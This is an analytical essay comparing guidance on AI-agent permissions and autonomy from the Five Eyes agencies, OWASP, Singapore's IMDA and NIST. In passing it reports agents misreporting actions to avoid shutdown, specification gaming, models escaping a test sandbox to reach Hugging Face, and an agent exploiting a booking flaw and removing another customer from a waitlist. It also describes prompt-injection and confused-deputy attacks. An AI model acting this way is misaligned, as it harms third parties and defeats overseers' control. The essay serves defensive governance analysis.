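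An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that the organisation had considered low-risk. Because the tool is connected to the agent, the attacker can now use the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs record these actions under the trusted agent's own identity, so the actions look legitimate and the attack takes longer to discover.

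The agencies call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that has authority a requester lacks and uses it for the requester without checking whether the requester is entitled to the result. The attacker in the scenario could not approve a payment directly, but can send the agent a carefully worded request that leads the agent to approve it. The update agent makes the same mistake when an insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to delete the logs.

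Least privilege would reduce the damage in the procurement case but not prevent all of it. An agent that approves purchases probably only needs to read contracts, so the organisation could remove its right to change them. It could not remove the right to approve payments, because that is the agent's job. Stopping a fraudulent payment therefore requires another control, such as a spending limit or a person who confirms large sums.

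The agencies call this weakness "privilege compromise" and say it occurs when an agent "gains more access rights than necessary for its function". Despite the term, the definition does not require an attacker. Misconfiguration or an overly broad grant is enough, so the procurement agent's privileges were compromised from the day it was deployed. The agencies' other examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

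This is close to what OWASP calls excessive permissions. It also has the same weakness as the UK code, because the organisation that deploys the agent decides what the agent's function is.

### Controls on access and autonomy

The guide contains more than a hundred recommended practices. Those on privileges add a time limit to the familiar rule of minimum access. According to an appendix on security prerequisites, organisations should restrict access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed. If part of a task requires extra rights, the agent should lose them as soon as that part ends.

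Just-in-time credentials put least privilege into practice. Anyone who steals a permanent key to a payment system can use it at any time. The agencies instead advise giving an agent a credential when it needs to perform a privileged action and having the credential expire when the job is complete. A thief would then have only a short time to steal it, but an attacker who controls the agent during that time could still use it.

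The agencies also want a central component, called a policy decision point, to recheck identity and authorisation for each request. In the support-agent scenario, the system instead checked permissions at startup and stored the answer. After an attacker compromised a scheduling component, the agent kept relying on the stored approval and called account-management functions that should have required a new check. Checking every request, which OWASP calls complete mediation, prevents the agent from relying on an outdated approval.

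These checks do not automatically solve the confused-deputy problem. If the policy decision point checks only whether the procurement agent may approve payments, it will allow a payment even when an attacker prompted the request. It also has to check who made the request and for what purpose. OWASP recommends that an agent acting on a user's behalf use that user's identity, so that it can do no more than the user could.

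The agencies instead emphasise giving every agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. This makes it easier to trace an action to an agent, but if the agent has broad rights, a user with fewer rights can still use them through the agent. An organisation can combine the two approaches by recording both the agent and the person who delegated the task. The agencies partly support this by asking for chains of delegation to be recorded and for delegations to expire.

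The agencies recommend an allow list that limits an agent to approved tools, in versions that the organisation regularly verifies as secure. They also suggest dividing the work among agents with fixed roles. For example, a "Reader" could collect information while a separate "Actuator" carries out actions. An injection in a document would then reach the Reader, which cannot act on it but could still pass on the attacker's instructions. The agencies therefore ask for strict controls on what one agent hands to another.

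The agencies say an agent's autonomy should grow in stages. The operator starts the agent with a restricted set of actions, which the agencies call the "action space", perhaps in an isolated test environment. The operator then gives the agent more access and independence if evaluations go well, and withdraws both if they go badly. The agencies also suggest rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

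Graduated autonomy, under which a good record can justify giving an agent wider powers, can conflict with least privilege, which limits access to what the task requires. Under least privilege, an agent assigned only to summarise email should not be able to send it, even after a year without errors. Operators can follow both rules if they widen access only when they assign a new task, but the agencies do not state this condition.

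The staged approach also depends on evaluations that the agencies consider weak. They warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that gaps in current methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Good test results are therefore a poor reason to remove a permission limit, since the limit protects the organisation even if the tests were wrong.

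### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies give their most restrictive advice in the introduction. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also advise organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all, since simplifying or abolishing a repetitive process may be safer than automating it.

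This advice addresses a gap in least privilege, which still allows dangerous permissions when a task requires them. An agent that runs a payroll, for example, needs access to salaries and bank accounts. A rule about which tasks are suitable prevents an organisation from justifying such permissions by choosing a task that requires them. OWASP's three root causes contain no comparable limit, because they cover only what exceeds the needs of a given task.

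The agencies are less clear about how strictly organisations should limit agents to low-risk tasks. They note that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence, and several of their recommendations cover high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks should rarely take. In their conclusion, they also use softer language than in the introduction, advising organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents incrementally. The limit could therefore be a lasting restriction or only a starting point. Most plausibly, it should hold until security practices and standards improve, since the agencies tie their caution to the immaturity of both. But they do not explain how to judge when that has happened, and they do not define a low-risk task.

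### Comparison with OWASP's three root causes

The guide covers permissions in more detail than OWASP's entry, which recommends narrow rights, acting under the user's own identity and checking each request. The agencies add expiry times, fresh proof of identity before each privileged call and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. A security engineer could have derived nearly all of this from ordinary identity management and zero trust, so the additional detail is not evidence that the agencies borrowed from OWASP.

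The agencies' guidance matches OWASP's least closely on functionality. OWASP asks whether the agent needs a tool and each of its functions, while the agencies' allow list depends on whether the tool is secure and comes from a trustworthy source. The mailbox assistant's tool could pass the agencies' test and still be able to send messages. The agencies' advice to minimise an application's scope is closer to OWASP's, but it appears only briefly in the appendix. The agencies largely omit the practitioners' distinction between what a tool can do and what its account is permitted to do.

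On autonomy, the agencies and OWASP agree that a person should approve high-impact actions. The agencies also insist that designers or operators decide when approval is necessary, because an agent might classify its own dangerous action as harmless. OWASP's 2025 entry leaves developers to identify high-impact actions, while the agencies say organisations should assess each action's potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that need review are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

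CISA's announcement blurs the distinction between autonomy and access. Its list of main recommendations describes "limiting agent autonomy" as not granting agents broad or unrestricted access (CISA, 2026). But an agent with access to a single folder can still delete everything in it without asking anyone. In OWASP's terms, such an agent has narrow permissions and excessive autonomy, and CISA's summary gives no reason to object to it.

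The agencies name OWASP several times but never use the phrase "excessive agency". They recommend the OWASP GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as sources of risk categories for threat modelling. They later write that OWASP's 2025 list and ATLAS focus on weaknesses in language models and so may miss attacks that affect only agents. This criticism does not apply to OWASP's separate list for agents, which came out five months before the guide and appears in the guide's reading list.

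Some of the guide's vocabulary resembles that of the newer list. Both have an entry on "rogue agents", and both cover cascading failures, insecure communication between agents and compromised third-party components. But OWASP defines a rogue agent as one that acts on aims of its own or conceals what it does, while the agencies mostly describe one that an attacker has compromised. The agencies consulted OWASP's work, as their citations show, and the shared topics suggest some influence, but the five risk classes do not follow OWASP's three causes.

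### Deception, structure and accountability

Some of the agencies' concerns go beyond agents having too much access. One is that an agent may mislead people even without an attacker. The agencies write that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities, and that an agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down. Another is specification gaming, in which an agent meets its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts.

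OWASP's definition of excessive agency already covers harmful outputs regardless of their cause, so a deceptive agent does not require a new rule about permissions. Monitoring does have to change, because an operator cannot rely on an agent's account of its actions if the agent may misreport them. The agencies advise using several independent monitors to compare agents' reports with system logs, and keeping agents in environments from which they cannot write to the logs. The second measure applies least privilege to protect the logs as evidence.

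Limiting access is less effective against structural risks. Even if each agent in a group has only the permissions it needs, the group may fail because one agent treats another's invented answer as fact. For such cases, the agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method developed at MIT that looks for hazards in the interactions between parts of a system, not only for faulty parts. They give no example of applying it to an agent, so its usefulness for agents has yet to be shown.

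Accountability is weaker when work passes through several agents, so the agencies recommend keeping common logs of all exchanges between agents and clearly assigning responsibility for errors. They acknowledge that long chains of reasoning produce huge, repetitive logs in which important events are easy to miss.

The guide is less strict than OWASP about where safeguards belong. OWASP wants systems outside the model to decide whether an action is allowed. The agencies recommend this too, but alongside measures that depend on a model's judgement, such as writing "do-not-do" rules into an agent's objectives or having a second agent check new tasks against policy. They justify this as defence in depth, and an extra layer can help. But they do not rank the measures, so an organisation that adopts only a few might choose a written prohibition over an account restriction, even though the restriction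 is the stronger safeguard.

### The guide's legal force

The guide is voluntary, and organisations face no penalty for ignoring it. The agencies mostly write that organisations "should" do something, or list measures as "recommended best practices". In places they use stronger language, writing that organisations "must" anticipate what could go wrong and that human oversight and monitoring are "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". This stronger wording shows how important the agencies consider the advice, but it does not create a duty.

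The guidance is intended for government, critical infrastructure and industry. The agencies mark which chapters matter most to developers, vendors and operators, but they do not assign each measure to one responsible party. A vendor might expect its customer to narrow an agent's permissions while the customer assumes the default settings are already narrow. NCSC-NZ's page for the publication, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), describes it as "practical guidance" to help organisations make informed decisions about risk.

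In the 2026 guide's disclaimer, the agencies say that the material is general and is not legal advice, and they accept no liability for losses from relying on it. CISA and its partners were more explicit in their December 2025 principles for operational technology, writing that the document imposes no requirements and that "All actions taken under this document are voluntary". The 2026 guide has no such sentence, but it is not binding either, since nothing in it creates an obligation.

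The guide scores low on obligation and delegation on Abbott and colleagues' scale, and its precision varies. An auditor could easily check whether agents authenticate one another with mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity. Deciding whether an agent has only the minimum privileges for its task takes judgement, and the agencies appoint nobody to decide.

The Australian Signals Directorate's companion publication, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, shows how flexible that judgement can be. It advises security teams to give AI tools minimal privileges and to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Yet in one of its scenarios, a team that tests an organisation's defences gives a model "relatively broad permissions" so that it can find weaknesses across the network. This is consistent with the advice,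 because the model needs to see many systems to find how small flaws combine into an attack. But a company with a less convincing reason could also argue that its model needs broad permissions.

### Applying the advice to two incidents

The Australian agency has twice used the guide to comment on an incident. On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype on a benchmark of hacking ability and had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards. While trying to obtain the benchmark's solution, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, gained an internet connection and then accessed Hugging Face.

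The agency took the incident as confirmation of its advice, and repeated that organisations should limit permissions to the minimum, keep human approval for high-impact actions and expand autonomy only as confidence grows. The incident also shows that permission limits work only if the software enforcing them is secure, and these models found a way through it. The agency's other recommendations, to isolate agents and use several overlapping protections, address what happened more directly. Minimal permissions still help because they reduce what an agent can reach before it finds a flaw.

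Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, recounts the other incident from a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC. A man named Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, asked OpenClaw, agent software running Anthropic's Claude model, to book him a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which Andrew had not asked it to do. AUSCERT, an Australian cyber security response team, says in its bulletin *Week in review* (2026) that the episode is "believed to be" the country's first known autonomous AI-powered cyber attack.

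The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published its response on 11 August, the day after ABC's report. It classed the incident as an example of goal misalignment and specification gaming, as described in the guide, and added that the agent could not reverse the removal. It then extended the guide's advice for organisations to individuals, saying they should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid granting broad access or decision-making authority, and review and approve what agents do, especially when other people or outside services are involved.

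The agency's diagnosis is convincing, but its advice about low-risk tasks would not have helped Andrew, because booking a gym class is a very low-risk task. The harm came from the method the agent chose. Narrower permissions from Andrew might not have prevented it either, since the agent apparently needed him to grant only access to the booking service, and a flaw in the service gave it the rest. In OWASP's terms, the clearest failure on the user's side was excessive autonomy, because the agent took a step that affected someone else without asking first.

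The gym's software accepted requests it should have refused, whoever sent them. The agency therefore advised businesses that run online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. Human approval could also have protected the other customer, but only if the agent had shown Andrew the removal as a separate step. He would not have learned about it from a request to confirm "book the class".

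## Limits on tools and on autonomy in Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework separated limits on an agent's autonomy from limits on its access. A few months later, CISA treated a limit on autonomy as if it were a limit on access when it summarised the Five Eyes guide. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates Singapore's telecoms and media, wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to the ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June.

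### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent's action-space as the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. A tool might work only inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, or it might reach the organisation's databases or an outside company's service. In each system, the agent may be able only to read data or also to change it. The number of tools is a poor measure of the action-space by itself, because a computer-use agent has one main tool, control of a computer and its browser, and can use it to do almost anything a person could do at that keyboard.

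IMDA treats an agent's autonomy as depending on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The instructions may prescribe every step or leave the plan to the agent. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the closest level, a person reviews every action. At the next, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment, and at the one after that, only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest level, the agent needs no approval, although someone may audit its actions afterwards.

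IMDA uses a software-engineering agent to show that either quantity can be large while the other is small.

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Lists the files in a directory but needs approval to open one, and cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, without write access or outside connections | Browses the web, writes and tests code, and deploys it independently |

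The diagnostic agent chooses which files to read and in what order, but it has no write access, so it cannot damage them even when nobody is paying attention. An agent that edits files under supervision could ruin a codebase if its reviewer approved the wrong change, which becomes more likely as the reviewer tires. Both are safer than an agent that deploys its own code.

Action-space covers two of OWASP's root causes, functionality and permissions, and autonomy roughly corresponds to the third. Combining functionality and permissions hides a difference that matters in OWASP's mailbox example. If the assistant's tool can send mail but its account is read-only, the agent cannot send anything, so sending is outside its action-space. OWASP would still advise removing the send function, which is sensible because one careless change to the account would make the function usable.

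IMDA's idea of autonomy is also broader than OWASP's, because it includes freedom to plan. An agent that follows a fixed procedure has little freedom to plan, but if the last step deletes a user's documents without asking, the agent has excessive autonomy in OWASP's sense, because nobody checks the deletion. Another agent might plan all its own work and still ask before deleting anything. An organisation that described only the first agent as having low autonomy would miss that it is the more dangerous of the two.

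Excessive agency is a defect by definition, but IMDA's terms, action-space and autonomy, describe properties that every agent has to some degree. An organisation therefore needs another way to decide how much of either is too much, and IMDA's answer is a risk assessment.

### Impact and likelihood

The assessment combines impact, meaning how bad a failure would be, with likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the use case can tolerate, whether the agent can access sensitive data or external systems, the range of actions it can take, and whether those actions are reversible. For example, an agent can easily move a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email to someone outside the company. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to external systems. It also rises if an outside party supplies or operates the agent,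 or if the agent is part of a complex system, such as one in which several agents hand work to one another.

Most parts of the action-space therefore affect the impact of a failure, while autonomy affects its likelihood. Access to external systems affects both. Strangers can write to the mailbox assistant, which makes an injection likely, and the assistant can send mail, which makes a successful injection harmful. Removing the send function reduces the potential harm but leaves the assistant just as exposed to injections.

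IMDA's definition of autonomy includes human involvement, but the matching risk factor in its assessment covers only whether the agent plans its own workflow or follows a set procedure. A company that worked through the factors one by one could give the same score to a payment agent that needs a person's approval and one that doesn't.

For attacks, IMDA recommends threat modelling and taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system to find where it could end up. In the mailbox example, a trace would start at the incoming message and lead to the send function.

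### Three limits, preferably enforced by software

Once an organisation has chosen a use case, IMDA advises it to consider limiting the agent's tools and systems, autonomy and area of impact. For tools and systems, IMDA recommends least privilege, which it applies to the agent's tools as well as its access to data. For instance, a coding assistant may not need open web search if it already has up-to-date software documentation. This resembles OWASP's advice on functionality, which the Five Eyes agencies largely left out.

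IMDA suggests limiting agents' autonomy with standard operating procedures, which fix the steps of a workflow in advance. It also says organisations should limit the area of impact by preparing ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline and confining risky work, such as running code, to an isolated environment.

An agent can be given more autonomy if the damage it could do is more tightly limited. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, began giving coding agents to its own developers in October 2025. It first allowed them only on lower-risk systems and only with their built-in tools. Later it let developers run agents in sandboxes, where the agents could carry out some commands without constantly asking for approval. Because the sandbox limited the damage, GovTech could spare its reviewers some of the requests that wear them down.

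IMDA prefers deterministic limits, which software enforces the same way every time, to instructions in a prompt. The Five Eyes agencies had recommended both without ranking them. Under IMDA's framework, if an agent must not use a tool, the organisation should block the call instead of telling the model not to make it. If the agent has to follow a procedure, the organisation should build the sequence of steps into the workflow. IMDA makes an exception for risks that fixed rules can't easily define, such as harmful content, which another model may be best at detecting. When a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review.

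IMDA does not always follow its preference. Two of its three sample controls for an agent's planning are prompts, one of which tells the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions. That may be unavoidable, since no access setting can determine whether a plan matches what the user meant.

The framework's clearest example of a hard limit comes from the payroll agent of Terminal 3, a data-privacy company based in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any that the credential doesn't allow, and keeps salaries and account numbers hidden from the agent. The cap limits how much money an error or attack could cost, but a payment below the cap could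 still be wrong.

### No more authority than the person behind the agent

As a rule of thumb for delegation, IMDA says people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. An employee who cannot open the salary files should not be able to have an agent open them. This addresses the confused-deputy problem. IMDA also combines OWASP's emphasis on the user's rights with the Five Eyes agencies' emphasis on a separate identity for each agent. It advises that every agent have its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that the organisation record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user.

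City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel test this kind of boundary in an internal agent that answers business questions. Knovel used seven accounts with different rights across four business areas. It held long conversations through the restricted accounts, gradually steering towards forbidden subjects such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. It compared the agent's answers with those authorised users received.

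The rule sets only an upper limit. An administrator who gives an agent every administrative right complies with it, so organisations also need least privilege. IMDA recommends both the rule and least privilege, along with permissions that expire. It acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when an agent serves several people with different rights, or creates sub-agents and delegates work to them.

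### Dayos and its three tiers

Dayos, a Singapore company that builds an agent platform called Hero, replaced its IT helpdesk software with an agent built on Hero. The switch took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. Before the agent went live, Dayos assigned each type of ticket to a tier by scoring how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review every step.

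| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the user is satisfied, and closes the ticket |
| 2 | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

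Dayos mainly limits autonomy in the first two tiers. In tier 1, only the user who asked for help checks an action beforehand, although a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. In tier 3, Dayos does not assign the work to the agent at all. This reduces the agent's action-space only if Dayos has also withheld the permissions, and IMDA does not say whether Dayos has done so.

The permissions matter because the agent itself judges how urgent and complex each ticket is. Dayos set the tiers, but a ticket gets the right treatment only if the agent classifies it correctly. An attacker could disguise a permission change, which belongs in tier 3, as a routine access request, which belongs in tier 1. If the agent's account cannot make the change, the attack fails even if the agent misclassifies the ticket. Because agents can be misled this way, the Five Eyes agencies wanted people to decide which actions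 need approval.

Dayos considers every tier 1 action reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again but cannot undo what the impostor has already read. The audits might expose the impostor, but they rely on the agent's recorded reasoning. Citing research by Anthropic, IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that such reasoning may not faithfully explain an agent's actions.

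Dayos made all of these decisions itself, and it will also decide whether to let the agent do some tier 3 work as safeguards improve. Because Dayos builds the platform, it has a commercial interest in showing that the agent can work alone. The 60 per cent figure is the share of the workload the agent handles without an engineer, but IMDA gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell how well the tiers work.

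### OpenClaw and its defaults

OpenClaw, the agent software in the Australian gym-booking incident, is an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack. Whoever installs it decides how to limit its tools and autonomy. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, applies the framework to OpenClaw, drawing on the experience of GovTech, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) and companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

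By default, OpenClaw inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, it can open any file that the user can, including the keys and tokens OpenClaw stores for logging in to other services. This satisfies the rule that an agent should have no more authority than its user, so the rule provides little protection without least privilege. In a shared chat channel, OpenClaw may also accept instructions from anyone present, so a stranger could use the owner's authority. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, including over 100 of high severity and more than ten critical ones.

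Most of IMDA's advice reduces the agent's action-space. IMDA advises users to run OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud instance, under an account with few privileges, and to give it only the files and applications it needs. It also recommends setting up several agents with narrow roles, such as one for calendars and another for code, instead of one with access to everything. The off switch, logs and network restrictions should be kept where the agent cannot disable them, because an agent that can do so "is not contained".

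IMDA advises letting OpenClaw handle low-risk work alone and requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. A system-level control should enforce this requirement where possible, since OpenClaw may ignore an instruction in the prompt. IMDA suggests testing this by asking OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits before deleting any files.

Users decide how much of this advice to adopt. IMDA describes a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because a personal assistant without much access isn't very useful. It asks users to accept the risks of broad access only as a deliberate choice, not by overlooking a default setting. A company with security staff can do that more easily than someone setting up an assistant at home. Some applications also don't let users restrict what an agent does inside them. OpenClaw's developers could protect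 more people by making the defaults stricter, but IMDA addressed its advice to users.

CSA issued its own advisory on OpenClaw on 28 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw*. Chinese authorities had taken a firmer approach in March, when they reportedly told government agencies and state-owned enterprises to avoid installing it, according to the human-resources publication People Matters.

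### What the footnotes reveal

IMDA's footnotes show OWASP's influence more clearly on threats than on limits. IMDA lists memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise as common threats and refers readers to OWASP's guide to agentic threats for fuller coverage. Its reading list also includes OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, but the phrase "excessive agency" does not appear in the framework.

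IMDA cites a World Economic Forum report, *AI Agents in Action*, for the distinction between action-space and autonomy. It takes the levels of human involvement from a paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It cites two consultancies, PwC for least privilege and McKinsey for isolated environments. It also cites Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing and delivery company, for operating procedures.

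IMDA had clearly consulted OWASP's work, but these citations are little evidence that the three limits came from OWASP. PwC or the World Economic Forum may themselves have drawn on OWASP, but advice on least privilege would not by itself show that they did.

Singapore's agencies supplied much of the technical content. IMDA based its description of an agent's components on GovTech's Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, CSA's draft addendum on securing agents and guidance from Anthropic. It also adapted CSA's account of the weaknesses that agents inherit from ordinary software and language models, and it recommends the GovTech and CSA documents for fuller lists of controls.

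CSA has since finalised that addendum. It consulted the public from 22 October to 31 December 2025, and the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG) submitted its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) the day before the deadline. The web page for the final text, CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), is dated 17 June 2026. One line there still describes the addendum as a release for public consultation, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) confirms that it is final and that its measures are voluntary. IMDA updated its framework on 5 June, before the final text was published, so the framework's footnotes still link to the draft.

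The addendum supplements CSA's October 2024 general guidelines on securing AI systems. It helps system owners map an agent's workflow, find points an attacker could exploit, and choose controls that suit the agent's capabilities. CSA illustrates the method with systems at different levels of autonomy, including ones for coding assistance, client onboarding and fraud detection.

### What changed in version 1.5

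IMDA received feedback from more than 60 companies after version 1.0 and responded mostly by adding material. The framework kept its four parts, which cover bounding risks, human accountability, technical controls and the responsibilities of end users. According to MDDI's description at the launch, the first version already included limits on autonomy and on access to tools.

IMDA added system complexity and the use of third-party agents to its risk factors, along with a passage on how groups of agents fail. In one example, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue agent blocks them. IMDA now also advises organisations to decide in advance which changes to an agent require a fresh review, since the effects of a small change can spread through connected workflows. The overview comparing fixed rules with prompts is also new.

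IMDA also strengthened its advice on human approval, which loses its value when reviewers approve everything by reflex. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them, or that the agent is usually right. An organisation would have to re-examine some of the approved actions to tell which.

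Companies supplied most of the new case studies. The June update to IMDA's May edition added one from MSD, a pharmaceutical company. MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency and reviews those at higher levels more strictly. By default, it also confines agents in a vendor's software to that vendor's platform, which limits what those agents can do even where MSD can't inspect how they work.

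Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and designed the system to have access to as much information as possible, which is hard to reconcile with least privilege. IMDA includes the company because of its stricter controls on an agent that communicates with outsiders, but does not comment on the internal agents' broad access.

### Who decides what risk is tolerable

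Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA mostly advises organisations to "consider" a measure. It does not set thresholds such as a maximum error rate or a payment size above which a person must approve. It asks organisations to judge for themselves whether the risk that remains after they apply their limits is tolerable. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the framework is low on obligation and delegation, and it is least precise about how much risk is acceptable.

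There is a good case for leaving thresholds out. If every payment above a fixed sum needed approval, Terminal 3 would have to stop its payroll each month, even though hardware already caps the transfer. The same rule would not prevent a helpdesk agent from resetting the wrong password. Officials also lack the evidence to choose good thresholds. *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026) reports Teo's statement in July that the errors and risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood". Guidance is easier to correct than a statute, and IMDA revised its framework after only four months.

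This argument is weaker when someone else bears the loss. A company weighs the risks of its agent against its own savings, but the customer whose data leaks and the gym member whom an agent removed from a waiting list had no part in that decision. Uncertainty about thresholds also doesn't explain why IMDA leaves the judgement entirely to the organisation. Even without setting a threshold, IMDA could have asked organisations to write down why they accepted the remaining risk, so that a customer or auditor could examine the reasoning.

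Singapore has started to provide for outside testing. On 14 October 2026, IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents, which checks the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms (AsiaOne, 2026, *No single safeguard is sufficient*). Accreditation could make test results more credible, but it does not by itself oblige a company to have its agent tested.

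The government may yet adopt stricter rules. Earlier that month, Teo said it was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). Her ministry held that existing guidelines already covered the risks of agents while it reviewed the safeguards (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). The Monetary Authority of Singapore has separate AI guidelines for financial institutions. On 4 November, Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners to develop safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

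## Agent permissions in NIST's profiles and control catalogues

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has for years had a least-privilege rule that assessors can check systems against. By late 2026, it had not published a version for AI agents. Its work on agents consisted mostly of suggestions, drafts and plans.

NIST publishes both risk profiles and control catalogues, which readers can easily confuse. A risk profile adapts one of NIST's general risk management frameworks to a particular technology or setting, and lists suggested actions or desired outcomes. NIST's profile for generative AI, for instance, suggests that organisations use threat modelling to anticipate risks. A company could follow this suggestion by spending an afternoon on threat modelling or by spending six months on it.

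A control catalogue lists safeguards, called controls, that each state what an organisation or its system must do, often with a blank for the organisation to fill in. For example, a control might require managers to review every account's access rights at an interval the organisation chooses. If it chooses 90 days and the last review was a year ago, it has not met the control. NIST's catalogue is Special Publication (SP) 800-53, and a companion volume, SP 800-53A, describes how to assess each control by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the system. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, while other organisations can choose to.

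### The Generative AI Profile of 2024

NIST's profile for generative AI is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), numbered AI 600-1. It accompanies the general framework of the same name, which NIST released in January 2023. The profile covers twelve risks, including false output, harmful bias and help with making weapons, with tables of suggested actions for managing them. Its use is voluntary, and NIST notes that not every action is relevant to every organisation.

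NIST published its generative AI profile in July 2024, about a year after OWASP began warning about excessive agency. The profile included very little on the subject.

| Subject | What the profile contains |
|---|---|
| Plugins | A suggestion to cover third-party plugins when documenting a system's impact, and a remark that access control for content from plugins is often "inconsistent or insufficient" |
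| Agents | The phrase "autonomous agents", once, in a list of security threats |
| Access to tools | A remark that monitoring AI systems' access to data and tools would help in assessing the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Access privileges | One mention, of attackers who use AI to help them gain higher privileges in a system they have entered |
| OWASP | One hyperlink to its list for language models, with no entry in the references |
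| Least privilege, excessive agency, autonomy | Nothing |

NIST's profile lists autonomous agents among its threats, between reverse engineering and model theft. NIST does not say whether it means agents that attackers use or the organisation's own agents. Elsewhere in the profile, the word "agents" refers to chemical or biological agents.

The remark about access control for plugins comes closest to OWASP's concerns, and the same page links to OWASP's whole list, though not specifically to the entry on excessive agency. The 2023 list also had a separate entry on insecure plugins, which fits the remark better. The link shows that NIST had consulted OWASP's work, but it is weak evidence that NIST had adopted excessive agency as a category. NIST also asked organisations to document and review plugins so that they could trace incidents, whereas OWASP wanted developers to give the model fewer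 plugins with narrower rights.

A company could follow the profile closely and still deploy OWASP's vulnerable mailbox assistant. It would record that the assistant uses a third-party mail tool, add the assistant to its inventory of AI systems, test it for prompt injection and prepare a way to switch it off. These steps are useful, and a good test might expose the attack, but no suggestion in the profile would lead the company to remove the assistant's ability to send mail or to give it a read-only account.

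One of the twelve risks, "Human-AI Configuration", mainly concerns how people respond to AI systems, including trusting them too much or becoming emotionally attached to them, rather than how autonomously the systems act. Excessive trust makes human approval a weaker safeguard, but NIST does not suggest which of a system's actions should need approval.

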